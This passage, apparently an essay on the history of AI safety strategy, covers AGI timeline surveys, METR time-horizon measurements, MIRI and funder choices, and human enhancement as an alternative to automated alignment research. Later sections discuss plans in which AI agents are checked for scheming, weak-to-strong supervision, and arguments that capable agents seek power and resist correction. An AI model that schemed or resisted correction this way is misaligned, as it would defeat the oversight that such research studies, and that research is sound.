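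Whether such experiments help with superhuman AI depends on how much it will resemble present models. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, expected AGI to be largely a scaled-up version of them. If so, researchers can develop safety methods on current models, and should be suspicious of any method that shows no sign of working there. But a method that works on current models may work only because they are weak. People could teach the robot a backflip because they could tell a good one from a bad one, but they may not be able to judge a plan made by an AI much smarter than they are.

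### What the surveys recorded

Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed AI researchers repeatedly after Müller and Bostrom's study.

| Survey | Who answered | What machines must be able to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 people from two conferences, a Greek AI association and the 100 most cited authors in AI | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |
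| 2016 | 352 researchers with papers at two leading machine learning conferences | Every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 researchers from the same two conferences | The same | About 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 researchers with papers at six leading venues | The same | 2047 |

The date for an even chance of human-level AI moved 21 years later between the first two surveys, although AlphaGo's victory fell between them. Differences between the surveys probably explain more of this shift than AI itself does, because the later definition is much stricter and the samples have little in common. Grace's question stayed the same from 2016 to 2022, and the answer hardly changed. The date then moved 13 years earlier in one year, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A small change in wording still made a large difference. When Grace asked in 2023 when machines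 could fully take over every occupation, instead of every task, the date for an even chance was 2116.

AI researchers in general did not shorten their timelines during the years when most plans dropped the enhancement path. The people who worried about AI had shortened theirs earlier, some after AlphaGo and others after GPT-3. In the spring of 2022, someone on the Effective Altruism Forum put the chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years above 30 percent and urged the movement's leaders to raise the alarm. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett said they thought the claim was strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it, partly because they feared a hasty reaction.

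Forecasts on prediction sites changed more than those in the surveys. In 2020, the typical forecast on Metaculus, where volunteers predict future events, was that general AI was about fifty years away. By the end of 2024, the typical forecast was that it would arrive in 2031. This convinced many people that general AI would come before uploading. In a later discussion of MIRI's 2024 strategy, a reader's first reason for putting all extra effort into a pause was that "uploading is intractable given AGI timelines".

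### How long a task can AI do?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has the most widely quoted measure of progress since then. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and uses the time they take to measure each task's difficulty. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t* is

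*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>),

where *β* sets how quickly success falls off with length. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50 percent time horizon.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Best model at the time | March 2025 | About 1 hour |
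| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

METR has changed its tasks over the years, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Growth has sped up. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. By April 2026, the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland had median estimates of 4 and 4.5 months (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks to METR's set and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially but getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

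Time horizon estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human task times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation tried.

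It is also unclear whether each doubling of the time horizon is equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to calculate that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the progress between GPT-4 and early 2025 less impressive, but it can't account for the growth since then.

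A 50 percent chance of success isn't enough for most jobs, and METR's February figures for Opus 4.6 gave a horizon of only about an hour at 80 percent success. Ordinary work is also messier than a test with checkable answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections of METR's trend with data from inside two AI companies. At 80 percent success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of employees. These results are strong evidence against using the horizon to predict when AI will replace a worker. They are weaker evidence about whether AI is improving, since its performance on messy work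 can lag far behind its test results and still improve steadily.

### The forecasts of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR thought the company was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it was open to several interpretations.

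The report still changed forecasts within days. The AI Futures Project had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75 percent. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) then explained that METR's estimate put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. All of the forecasters now think that, unless somebody deliberately slows development, 2027 will probably bring a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI so good that a company would rather have it alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before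 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had assigned a probability of under 4 percent to an acceleration this large by November. That is a reason both to take the new evidence seriously and not to rely too heavily on the model. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) moved strongly towards expecting AI to take over AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards. Research had doubled in speed without running short of computing power for experiments, which rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still come later.

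### Do models only copy people?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher who now works to speed up reprogenetics, thinks such forecasts are overconfident. He grants that reprogenetics is almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years, but he disagrees with people who are more than 80 percent sure that it will. His *FAQ* (2026) explains the rapid rise in ability by arguing that models mostly absorb skills that people have already worked out and written down. They are good at something roughly when there is a lot of human data about it. On this view, a model's wide knowledge is weak evidence that it could have produced that knowledge itself.

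Benson-Tilsen developed the argument in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Abram Demski, who put about 50 percent on a rapidly self-improving general AI by 2029. Benson-Tilsen argues that a child works out the concept of a chair mostly alone and then learns the word for it, whereas a language model gets both from people. He thinks a strong mind requires many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through a vast search and humans mostly haven't found. He also points out that models need much more data than people do and that they did badly on new problems.

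Demski first argued that since GPT-2 wrote like a middle-school pupil and GPT-4 like an undergraduate, it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would be no coincidence if the data came from humans, and Demski accepted that this defeated his argument as stated.

A model that only imitates text is limited by what people write, but developers have already raised that limit twice. Training on human preferences raises it to what people can recognise as good. Training on problems with checkable answers raises it further, because a model can try many lines of reasoning and learn from those that work, including ones nobody has thought of before. New limits may appear, but developers who fail to overcome them can try again, while someone trying to make a superintelligence safe may not get a second chance.

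Demski also reported that when he asked models to prove new theorems, they typically produced a plausible argument that assumed what it was meant to prove. Evidence from 2026 has made that observation out of date. In November, mathematicians got a proof, found with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann had stated in 1859.

Nobody had written a proof for a model to copy. The result is strong evidence against the idea that AI does poorly on anything truly new, but it doesn't refute everything Benson-Tilsen said. Mathematics is unusually well suited to training on checkable answers, and a theorem follows from axioms that people already accept. A system might be very good at deriving theorems and still be poor at inventing concepts, or at learning from as little data as a child does. Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that he was "pretty fine" with AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before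 the world ends, but he thought designing nanomachinery was a different order of problem.

Benson-Tilsen also argues that AI will not greatly accelerate the most important research, because coding isn't what holds it back. METR's estimate for Anthropic is evidence against this, although faster progress in the current line of research doesn't prove that it leads to AGI. Work that is hard to check would be a better test, and AI's record on it is mixed. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But the newest models' designs were rated "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

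## 2012 to 2022: Where the money and people went

MIRI announced in April 2013 that it would do only research (MIRI, 2013). This was about six months after the ImageNet result and years before AlphaGo or GPT-3 shortened most people's timelines. MIRI had previously also taught people to reason better and run an annual conference called the Singularity Summit, but the teaching had moved to the Center for Applied Rationality, and Singularity University had acquired the Summit.

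MIRI also shifted away from strategic research, which had been much of its earlier work and included Shulman's paper on emulations. MIRI still thought good strategic research was very valuable, but planned to spend only a minority of its budget on it. Few people could do it, and newcomers found it hard to catch up because little of it had been written down clearly. Academics tended to ignore it because it crossed several disciplines and relied on assumptions they didn't share.

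It was easier to interest people in mathematics, because a mathematician can quickly understand a well-stated problem and enjoy working on it without holding any particular belief about AI. MIRI also had an advantage in this area because Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else on the mathematics of Friendly AI. A small workshop cost only about $5,000.

### The mathematics of Friendly AI

One problem MIRI wanted to solve was the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove, in some formal system *T*, that the action is safe, and it wants to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule. It first has to show that it can trust the successor's proofs. For every relevant statement *P*, it must therefore prove in *T* that

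if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true.

But according to Löb's theorem, *T* can prove this about *P* only if it can already prove *P*. The AI can therefore vouch only for conclusions it can prove one at a time, which defeats the purpose of building something smarter. It could approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but then each generation's system would be weaker than the one before.

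MIRI's first workshop, in November 2012, had four participants and made progress on a related limit. Alfred Tarski had shown that a consistent system of this kind can't define truth for its own sentences. Paul Christiano and his co-authors got around this by giving each sentence *φ* a probability ℙ(*φ*) instead of calling it true or false. In their system, for any numbers *a* and *b*,

if *a* < ℙ(*φ*) < *b*, then ℙ(*a* < ℙ(*φ*) < *b*) = 1.

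The system can therefore describe its own probabilities to within any margin of error, but never exactly, and this inexactness avoids the contradiction. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on the draft within hours of MIRI posting it.

None of this work involved neural networks. MIRI's stated reasons for the change included neither deep learning nor any argument against enhancement. In *Greetings from The Executive Director*, Muehlhauser told supporters that the move had been MIRI's goal "for roughly a decade". Five months later he published the list of six options, two of which were enhancement. So he apparently thought that mathematics was the best use of one small organisation, but that other people should still consider making humans smarter.

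In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI took the same approach further. It would finish a few strategic projects and then leave most strategy and public outreach to others, including FHI, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and the new Future of Life Institute. This division of labour was sensible for work that another group had taken on, but nobody had taken on enhancement, and MIRI was now giving up most of the research that compared enhancement with the alternatives.

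### Karnofsky's objections

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, later controlled far more money than MIRI ever had, but he began as a critic. In May 2012 he published a long critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, and advised against funding it. A reader reposted part of the critique as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*.

Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that the Institute had designed what it believed was a Friendly AI, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked its argument that the design was safe. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 percent if anyone switched the AI on. The proof might contain a mistake, or the formal definition of safety might be wrong. The AI might have a flawed picture of the world, which would show up only after it had made big changes.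 He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and this plan allowed for no experiments.

Karnofsky suspected that the task was "beyond the abilities even of the best team of humans", and cited Wei Dai's comment that researchers in cryptography keep finding errors in published proofs of security. Wei Dai had concluded from a similar premise that the world needed more able humans. Karnofsky concluded that developers should build AI as a tool that works out answers for people to use, rather than as an agent that acts on its own. One reader replied that even a team likely to fail should try to make AI Friendly, because otherwise somebody would almost certainly build an unfriendly one.

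MIRI kept talking to Karnofsky. In October 2013, it discussed its strategy with him, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, and it published the discussion the following January (MIRI, 2014). Amodei later led safety research at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic.

### The money arrives

In 2014 the field was still tiny. MIRI, the only place offering full-time jobs in Friendly AI research, hoped to raise $1.7 million that year and considered that a stretch.

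In January 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others had started the year before. That summer the institute divided about $7 million among 37 projects on subjects such as checking that software does what it should, learning human preferences, and autonomous weapons. MIRI got $250,000. One small project studied AI with brain-like motivation, but none aimed to make people smarter or emulate a brain.

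OpenAI followed in December 2015, with $1 billion in pledges from Musk and other donors. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and Sam Altman had written to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. So deep learning affected where the money went, through rivalry between companies, before it had much effect on surveys of when AGI would arrive.

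By then Karnofsky had changed his mind about AI risk, after prominent people took Bostrom's *Superintelligence* seriously. He ran Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy soon became the field's largest funder.

| Year | Recipient of Open Philanthropy's money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
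| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | About $1.2 million |
| 2016 | Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, at Berkeley | About $5.6 million |
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million |
| 2017 | University research groups | Almost $10 million |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million |
| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, at Georgetown | $55 million |

MIRI welcomed its 2016 grant from Open Philanthropy, which had a strong chance of renewal, as a way to expand. But in 2017 it received less than a tenth of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety. Daniel Dewey, who worked on the grants, thought MIRI was about the right size because few AI researchers supported its approach. MIRI had chosen mathematics in 2013 partly because it expected academics to take it up. By 2017 they hadn't, and Open Philanthropy, its main funder, was holding back for that reason.

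The Georgetown grant funded policy research and was larger than the OpenAI grant. Other governance groups started around the same time, including the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of FHI. They hired more slowly than the technical groups until ChatGPT came out. In 2022, about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 100 on governance, policy and advocacy. By 2025, the figures were about 600 and 500. The number of Google Scholar profiles that list AI governance as a research interest rose from 45 to more than 300 over the same three years.

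### What enhancement and emulation received

These funders gave close to nothing to enhancement or emulation for the sake of AI safety, but they did pay for some of the underlying biology. In July 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $2 million over four years for Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz at Caltech, who studies how a single cell develops into an embryo with all its tissues. In 2023 it also made a grant to the Social Science Genetic Association Consortium, which produced the Rietveld study that people used for early estimates of embryo selection. It classified that grant under scientific tools and techniques.

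How much of this counts as support for enhancement is debatable. *Will human intelligence augmentation / embryo selection get $10m+ from EA funders*, a forecasting question with a 2030 deadline, includes the remark that Open Philanthropy already funds "a lot" of research towards iterated embryo selection. Someone at Open Philanthropy may have had enhancement in mind, but it presented the Caltech grant as reproductive biology. A grant with that purpose doesn't create jobs for people who want to make alignment researchers smarter, or pay anyone to plan how to do so before AGI.

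The clearest exception came in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for Tallinn to make, announced a round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment" worth $2 million to $4 million, out of $20 million to $40 million for the year. The fund said it hoped that enhancement, especially of intelligence, would let humans keep pace with AI economically and avoid being replaced by it, which is closer to Moravec's hope than to Wei Dai's plan. It also chose climate change and animal welfare as themes, saying that these themes were for work that might not have found support in its earlier rounds.

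Emulation may not get much of even that. Benson-Tilsen, one of the people chosen to evaluate the applications, wrote in *SFF’s HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I’d like to see* (2026) that he was sceptical of brain emulation, partly because it is difficult but mainly because it is dangerous. He said an applicant would first have to change his mind about safety. He was more interested in methods that could make people into geniuses than in small improvements. The fund planned to announce its choices by the end of November.

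### The taboo on genetic enhancement

In the twentieth century, governments that wanted a more intelligent population sterilised people by force. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people. Officials had labelled many of them "feeble-minded", sometimes on the basis of intelligence tests. The Supreme Court approved the practice in 1927. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 people under a 1933 law and later murdered disabled people in large numbers. Anyone who proposes to raise intelligence through genetics has to explain how their plan differs from these programmes.

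More recent events added to the difficulty. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment as reckless, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. In the United States, Congress had already stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of edited embryos. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email about race and intelligence that he had sent to a mailing list in the 1990s. The Centre for Effective Altruism publicly condemned his words, and the episode gave effective altruist organisations another reason to avoid the subject.

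Benson-Tilsen tried to reopen the discussion of reprogenetics in *New cause area*, a March 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thinks people overestimate the taboo against it. By his rough estimate, about 45 percent of the public would accept it to prevent disease and 30 percent to raise intelligence. If effective altruists had collectively decided against it, he wrote, they owed it to everyone to say so publicly.

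The first critic to respond had two objections, which applied whether or not the technology works. Effective altruists run health programmes in poor countries, and the critic thought that repeated discussion of eugenics "severely risks our reputation and credibility" there. The critic also thought it drives away people from racial groups that have suffered oppression and genocide in the name of eugenics. The critic expected these harms even if nobody mentioned race, and was tired of explaining this every six months.

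Another critic accepted that Benson-Tilsen wanted to avoid coercion and racism, but pointed out that once the technology exists, voters or dictators will decide how to use it. The critic imagined Bulgarians adopting enhancement while Romanians ban it, and expected the Bulgarians to treat the Romanians as inferiors, since people who regard another group as genetically inferior have nearly always mistreated it. Benson-Tilsen answered that enhanced children would vary so much, and overlap so much with everyone else, that they wouldn't form a clear group. He also wanted the technology to be cheap, legal and available to anyone, and to appear first in a liberal democracy. Those conditions would help, but an inventor can't arrange them.

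Someone else suggested removing lead from the environment instead, which they estimated would raise IQ for less than a dollar per point. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this would be excellent, but said that lead can only be removed once. Removing it brings people up to the ability they would otherwise have had, and he wants more people who are far above the present average.

Outside effective altruism, critics link enhancement to the AI industry itself. In the Center for Genetics and Society's *Is AI the End of the World as We Know It?* (2026), Pete Shanks writes that AI leaders have more than enough money to invest in "designer babies". He points to Altman's backing of Preventive, which works on editing embryos, and Conception, which is trying to make human eggs from stem cells. Making eggs that way is also one of the main missing steps in iterated embryo selection. So the head of an AI company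 has put money into technology that safety funders mostly ignored.

The objection about reputation seems strong for a movement that also distributes malaria nets, but much weaker for a separate organisation that works only on enhancement. The taboo probably also affected people who never took part in these arguments. *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project*, an appeal for a nonprofit that Benson-Tilsen co-founded, says that academics face pressure to avoid unnecessary controversy and rarely discuss plans for reprogenetics, and that funding rules restrict work on human embryos. His *FAQ* adds that many people consider enhancement one of humanity's few real hopes, but more of them will admit it in private than in public.

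### Checking the explanations against the dates

An explanation has to fit the order of events, and each of the usual ones fits only some of them.

| Explanation | When it applied | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI was better at mathematics, and academics would take it up | From 2013 | Why nobody else took on enhancement |
| Emulation research might lead to neuromorphic AI | From about 2011 | Why genetic enhancement got so little money |
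| The largest funder preferred established institutions and researchers | From 2015 | MIRI's own narrowing |
| Genetic enhancement was taboo | Throughout | Why emulation also got so little money |
| Deep learning shortened timelines | From 2016 for some people, and 2020 for many more | MIRI's narrowing, and most of the early grants |

Deep learning is the most popular explanation, but it came too late to account for the first choices. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at at least 10 percent. That was enough to justify working on AI safety, but it still left up to a 90 percent chance that a child born that year would reach adulthood before transformative AI arrived. A funder might reasonably concentrate on the early, more dangerous cases, but the estimate did not justify dismissing enhancement simply because it would arrive too late.

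Emulation has no history of forced sterilisation, it doesn't involve embryos, and hardly anyone would call it eugenics. If the taboo were the main reason for dropping the enhancement path, emulation should have done better than genetics. It didn't, though it had problems of its own, especially the risk of speeding up AI development. The taboo also didn't stop MIRI from announcing Shulman and Bostrom's paper on embryo selection in 2013, five years before the gene-edited twins were born. The taboo better explains why enhancement failed to grow once there was money than why anyone abandoned it.

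The two parts of the enhancement path seem to have lost out for different reasons before timelines shortened. People worried that emulation would backfire, and genetics was slow, controversial and nobody's job. The new money went to organisations that could already hire people, which by 2015 were those working on AI or policy. Shorter timelines then made it much harder to argue for reconsidering either part.

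### Ngo's retrospective and Wei Dai's reply

Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, began a five-part history of AI alignment on LessWrong in August 2026. He argues that the field gave up on a deep scientific understanding of intelligence in exchange for prestige and influence, and sped up the technology it was worried about. He blames Karnofsky for judging ideas by the status of the people who held them. Karnofsky had heard MIRI's arguments in 2007 and discounted them for eight years, largely because nobody impressive endorsed them. When he changed his mind, he gave most of the money to prestigious institutions instead of the people who had been right.

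The OpenAI grant is Ngo's main example. Open Philanthropy's $30 million would have added 3 percent to the $1 billion that donors had pledged. But according to TechCrunch, OpenAI received only about $133 million in donations, which would make Open Philanthropy's share more than a fifth.

In the next part, *What just happened?*, Ngo describes how safety researchers at OpenAI helped make language models useful. Christiano, Amodei and others developed the method of training models on human preferences. Amodei led the effort to scale up GPT-3, partly on the grounds that safety researchers needed stronger models to study. Some researchers joined WebGPT, a project that let a model look things up online, because they hoped this would make models more honest. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into AI.

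People often defended such work by appealing to an overhang, a stock of unused resources that could cause a sudden jump later. Christiano argued, for example, that the world would be safer if the training run that produced transformative AI cost $10 billion than if it cost $1 billion, because less room would remain for a sudden increase in spending. This makes sense if something else, such as chip supply, ultimately limits progress. Ngo objects that safety researchers found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment and public interest, each time assuming that some other limit would hold, but if they loosen every limit, AI just arrives sooner.

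Christiano has replied that training on human preferences mattered little for ChatGPT, since training on examples of good dialogue would have had a similar effect. Ngo finds this hard to reconcile with OpenAI's result that people preferred a small model trained on preferences to one more than a hundred times its size. A commenter on the first part made a probably better defence, arguing that advancing AI was much easier than aligning it, and that telling people AGI matters was always going to make some of them race to build it. If so, it isn't clear that the field had a better option.

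Ngo now works on agent foundations, which grew out of MIRI's mathematics, and he admits that he could be accused of promoting his own research area. Although he is a harsh critic of the field's priorities, he mainly wants a different kind of alignment research. *did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a response to his history, quotes his list of mistakes that people are still making. The list includes building automated alignment researchers, trusting Anthropic too much, and trying to convince the US government to take AGI much more seriously, but it doesn't include neglecting human enhancement.

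Wei Dai replied that Ngo was too kind to MIRI. For about as long as Karnofsky was wrong about AGI, MIRI had planned to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team that might include only one philosopher. Wei Dai argued that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more in 2016, it would have been funding that plan. He thought the real lesson was that humans are very bad at strategy and philosophy.

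Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Wei Dai answered that MIRI had never clearly withdrawn it, and that a former MIRI researcher had told him about attempts to recruit people for a serious push towards AGI. The record from 2013 is mixed. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser had agreed on a mission statement under which MIRI would build such an AI only "as necessary", and Muehlhauser hoped it wouldn't be necessary. Ngo also argued that MIRI's plan at least failed gracefully, because its first step was to understand the problem and MIRI never got past that step. That seems fair as a comparison with OpenAI, but it doesn't show that more money for MIRI would have been well spent. MIRI had also stopped paying for much strategic research by then.

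### The 3000th person and the 3rd

One explanation, from Benson-Tilsen, is that people choose the cause they think is most important without checking how many others have already chosen it. If they all rank AI safety first and enhancement second, AI safety gets everything, even if enhancement is nearly as good. This could happen without anyone misjudging enhancement.

Suppose that ten donors have $1 million each, that *x* million dollars does √*x* units of good in enhancement, and that the same amount does 1.2 × √*x* in AI safety. If each donor gives to the better cause, the total is 1.2 × √10, or about 3.8 units. If they instead put $5.9 million into AI safety and $4.1 million into enhancement, they get about 4.9 units, roughly 30 percent more. (The numbers are invented, but any case with steeply diminishing returns works in a similar way.)

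In his *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen asks whether you would rather be the 3000th person working on AI safety, the 300th working on AI regulation, or the 3rd working to speed up human intelligence amplification. The figure of 3,000 is high if it counts only people at dedicated organisations. *Safety Research & Resources*, an overview of the field, puts that total, including governance, at about 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, growing by about 25 percent a year, which implies around 1,400 now. The overview also cites an estimate by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, of "several thousand people" if you include researchers at AI companies and universities, so 3,000 is reasonable on this broader definition. The figure of 300 for regulation is probably too low, since about 500 people already worked in governance, policy and advocacy in 2025.

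The figure of three is harder to defend. Genetics and reproductive technology are large academic fields, and several companies are developing embryo selection, embryo editing or eggs from stem cells. Benson-Tilsen can reasonably leave out most of the people doing this work, because they would be doing it even if nobody worried about AI. But if he counts AI safety broadly, he should do the same for enhancement.

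If *n* people already work on AI safety and *m* on enhancement, then with the same square-root returns, one more person does more good in AI safety only if that cause is at least √(*n*/*m*) times as important as enhancement.

| People in AI safety | People in enhancement | How many times more important AI safety must be |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3 | 32 |
| 1,400 | 3 | 22 |
| 1,400 | 30 | 7 |
| 4,000 | 300 | 4 |

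Someone who thinks enhancement would be as valuable as alignment research if it came in time, but has only a one in ten chance of doing so, would consider AI safety ten times as important. They should then join enhancement if three people work on it, but not if thirty do. The argument is therefore much more sensitive to the number of people working on enhancement than to the number working on AI safety. It also holds only if the first few people achieve the most, which may not be true in biology, where three people without a laboratory might achieve almost nothing.

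The idea that nobody was coordinating describes quite well how students chose careers and small donors chose charities. It describes Open Philanthropy less well, because from 2015 on it supplied most of the philanthropic money for AI safety and could see, without coordinating with anyone, that its own grants left enhancement out.

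## 2021 to 2026: AI researchers or enhanced humans?

In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the alignment research it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". A year later Yudkowsky saw no way out "through hard work alone". Few people outside MIRI were that pessimistic, but many doubted that a few hundred human researchers could solve alignment before somebody built AGI. Wei Dai had started from a similar doubt in 2011. The field still wanted better problem solvers, and most of it now expects AI systems to do the alignment research, while a minority that includes MIRI's leaders would leave it to enhanced humans.

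### OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team led by Jan Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far and gave it four years. The team's goal, which Carlsmith quotes, was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI would then run this researcher on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align increasingly capable systems. Salamon had wanted emulations for much the same reason, because they can be copied and sped up, but OpenAI's plan didn't require scanning a brain.

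The team studied how a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, since people will be the weak supervisors if AI overtakes them. In *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), they trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as good as GPT-2, including its mistakes. Let *w* be the weak model's score, *s* the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and *m* its score after training on the weak model's answers. The share of the gap that the strong model recovers is

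(*m* − *w*) / (*s* − *w*).

A score of 0 means the strong model has only learned to imitate its supervisor, and a score of 1 means the supervisor's bad answers did no harm. On language tasks, the best method brought GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5, far above its supervisor. By 2026 researchers were letting AI agents look for ways to raise this same score.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had resigned. Leike moved to Anthropic, and the idea survived. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, calls the use of AI to speed up safety research the labs' main alignment strategy. Researchers at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describe a typical version of the plan (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*):

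1. A developer builds Agent 0, which can run alignment experiments, and confirms that it isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't covertly pursuing a hidden goal.
2. Many copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on aligning its successor, Agent 1. Together they estimate the probability that Agent 1 isn't scheming.
3. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which helps to assess Agent 2.
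4. The process repeats, and people do a smaller share of the work each time.

The hope is that each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, so aligning it never requires research that the previous agent can't do. But the chain has to hold at every link. If each handover has an independent chance *p* of going wrong without anybody noticing, the chance that *n* of them all go right is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

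With *p* at 5 percent, ten handovers all succeed only about 60 percent of the time.

### Whose values would the researchers have?

In his 2025 essay on waystations, Carlsmith compared the two kinds of future problem solver, which he called "future AI labor" and "enhanced human labor". AI researchers, like emulations, would be fast and easy to copy.

Enhanced people appeal mainly because they have human motives by default. A developer has to give an AI researcher its motives and then check whether that worked, which is a smaller version of the problem the AI is supposed to solve. Supporters of automation hope that the smaller version is much easier. People can check much of what a roughly human-level AI does and restrict its access to computers and money. Carlsmith counts an emulation of a person as enhanced human labor only if it is accurate enough to keep that person's values. Otherwise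 he counts it as an AI.

He doubts that human motives are as reassuring as they sound. The argument that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to seek power applies to human goals too. He thinks we live fairly comfortably with other people's motives mostly because no individual can normally take over, and history gives little reason to expect that people would refuse the chance. Humans also aren't especially "corrigible" (willing to let others correct them or shut them down), while a developer might be able to build an AI that is. Developers also put far more deliberate effort into shaping an AI's motives than anyone puts into shaping a person's.

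These doubts seem strong for emulations and much weaker for children born after embryo selection. A thousand fast copies of one person might have a real chance to seize power, but a person with an IQ of 170 still has one body, works at ordinary speed and needs other people's cooperation.

Anyone who prefers enhanced humans because they think alignment is too hard for AI researchers also has to explain why an enhanced human could solve the problem if a trustworthy AI as good as the best human scientists couldn't. One possible answer is that the enhanced human would be much better than the best scientists alive, but embryo selection can't be relied on to produce such a person soon. Another is that the AI might not be trustworthy, but then the disagreement is about trust and has little to do with ability.

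The two approaches can also be combined. Carlsmith mentions using a narrow scientific AI to help develop emulation, which might make enhancement possible sooner. AI could also help governments negotiate and monitor a pause. He adds that if governments could already impose a pause and only lack the will, it isn't clear how much AI labor alone would help.

### Ten failures in small models

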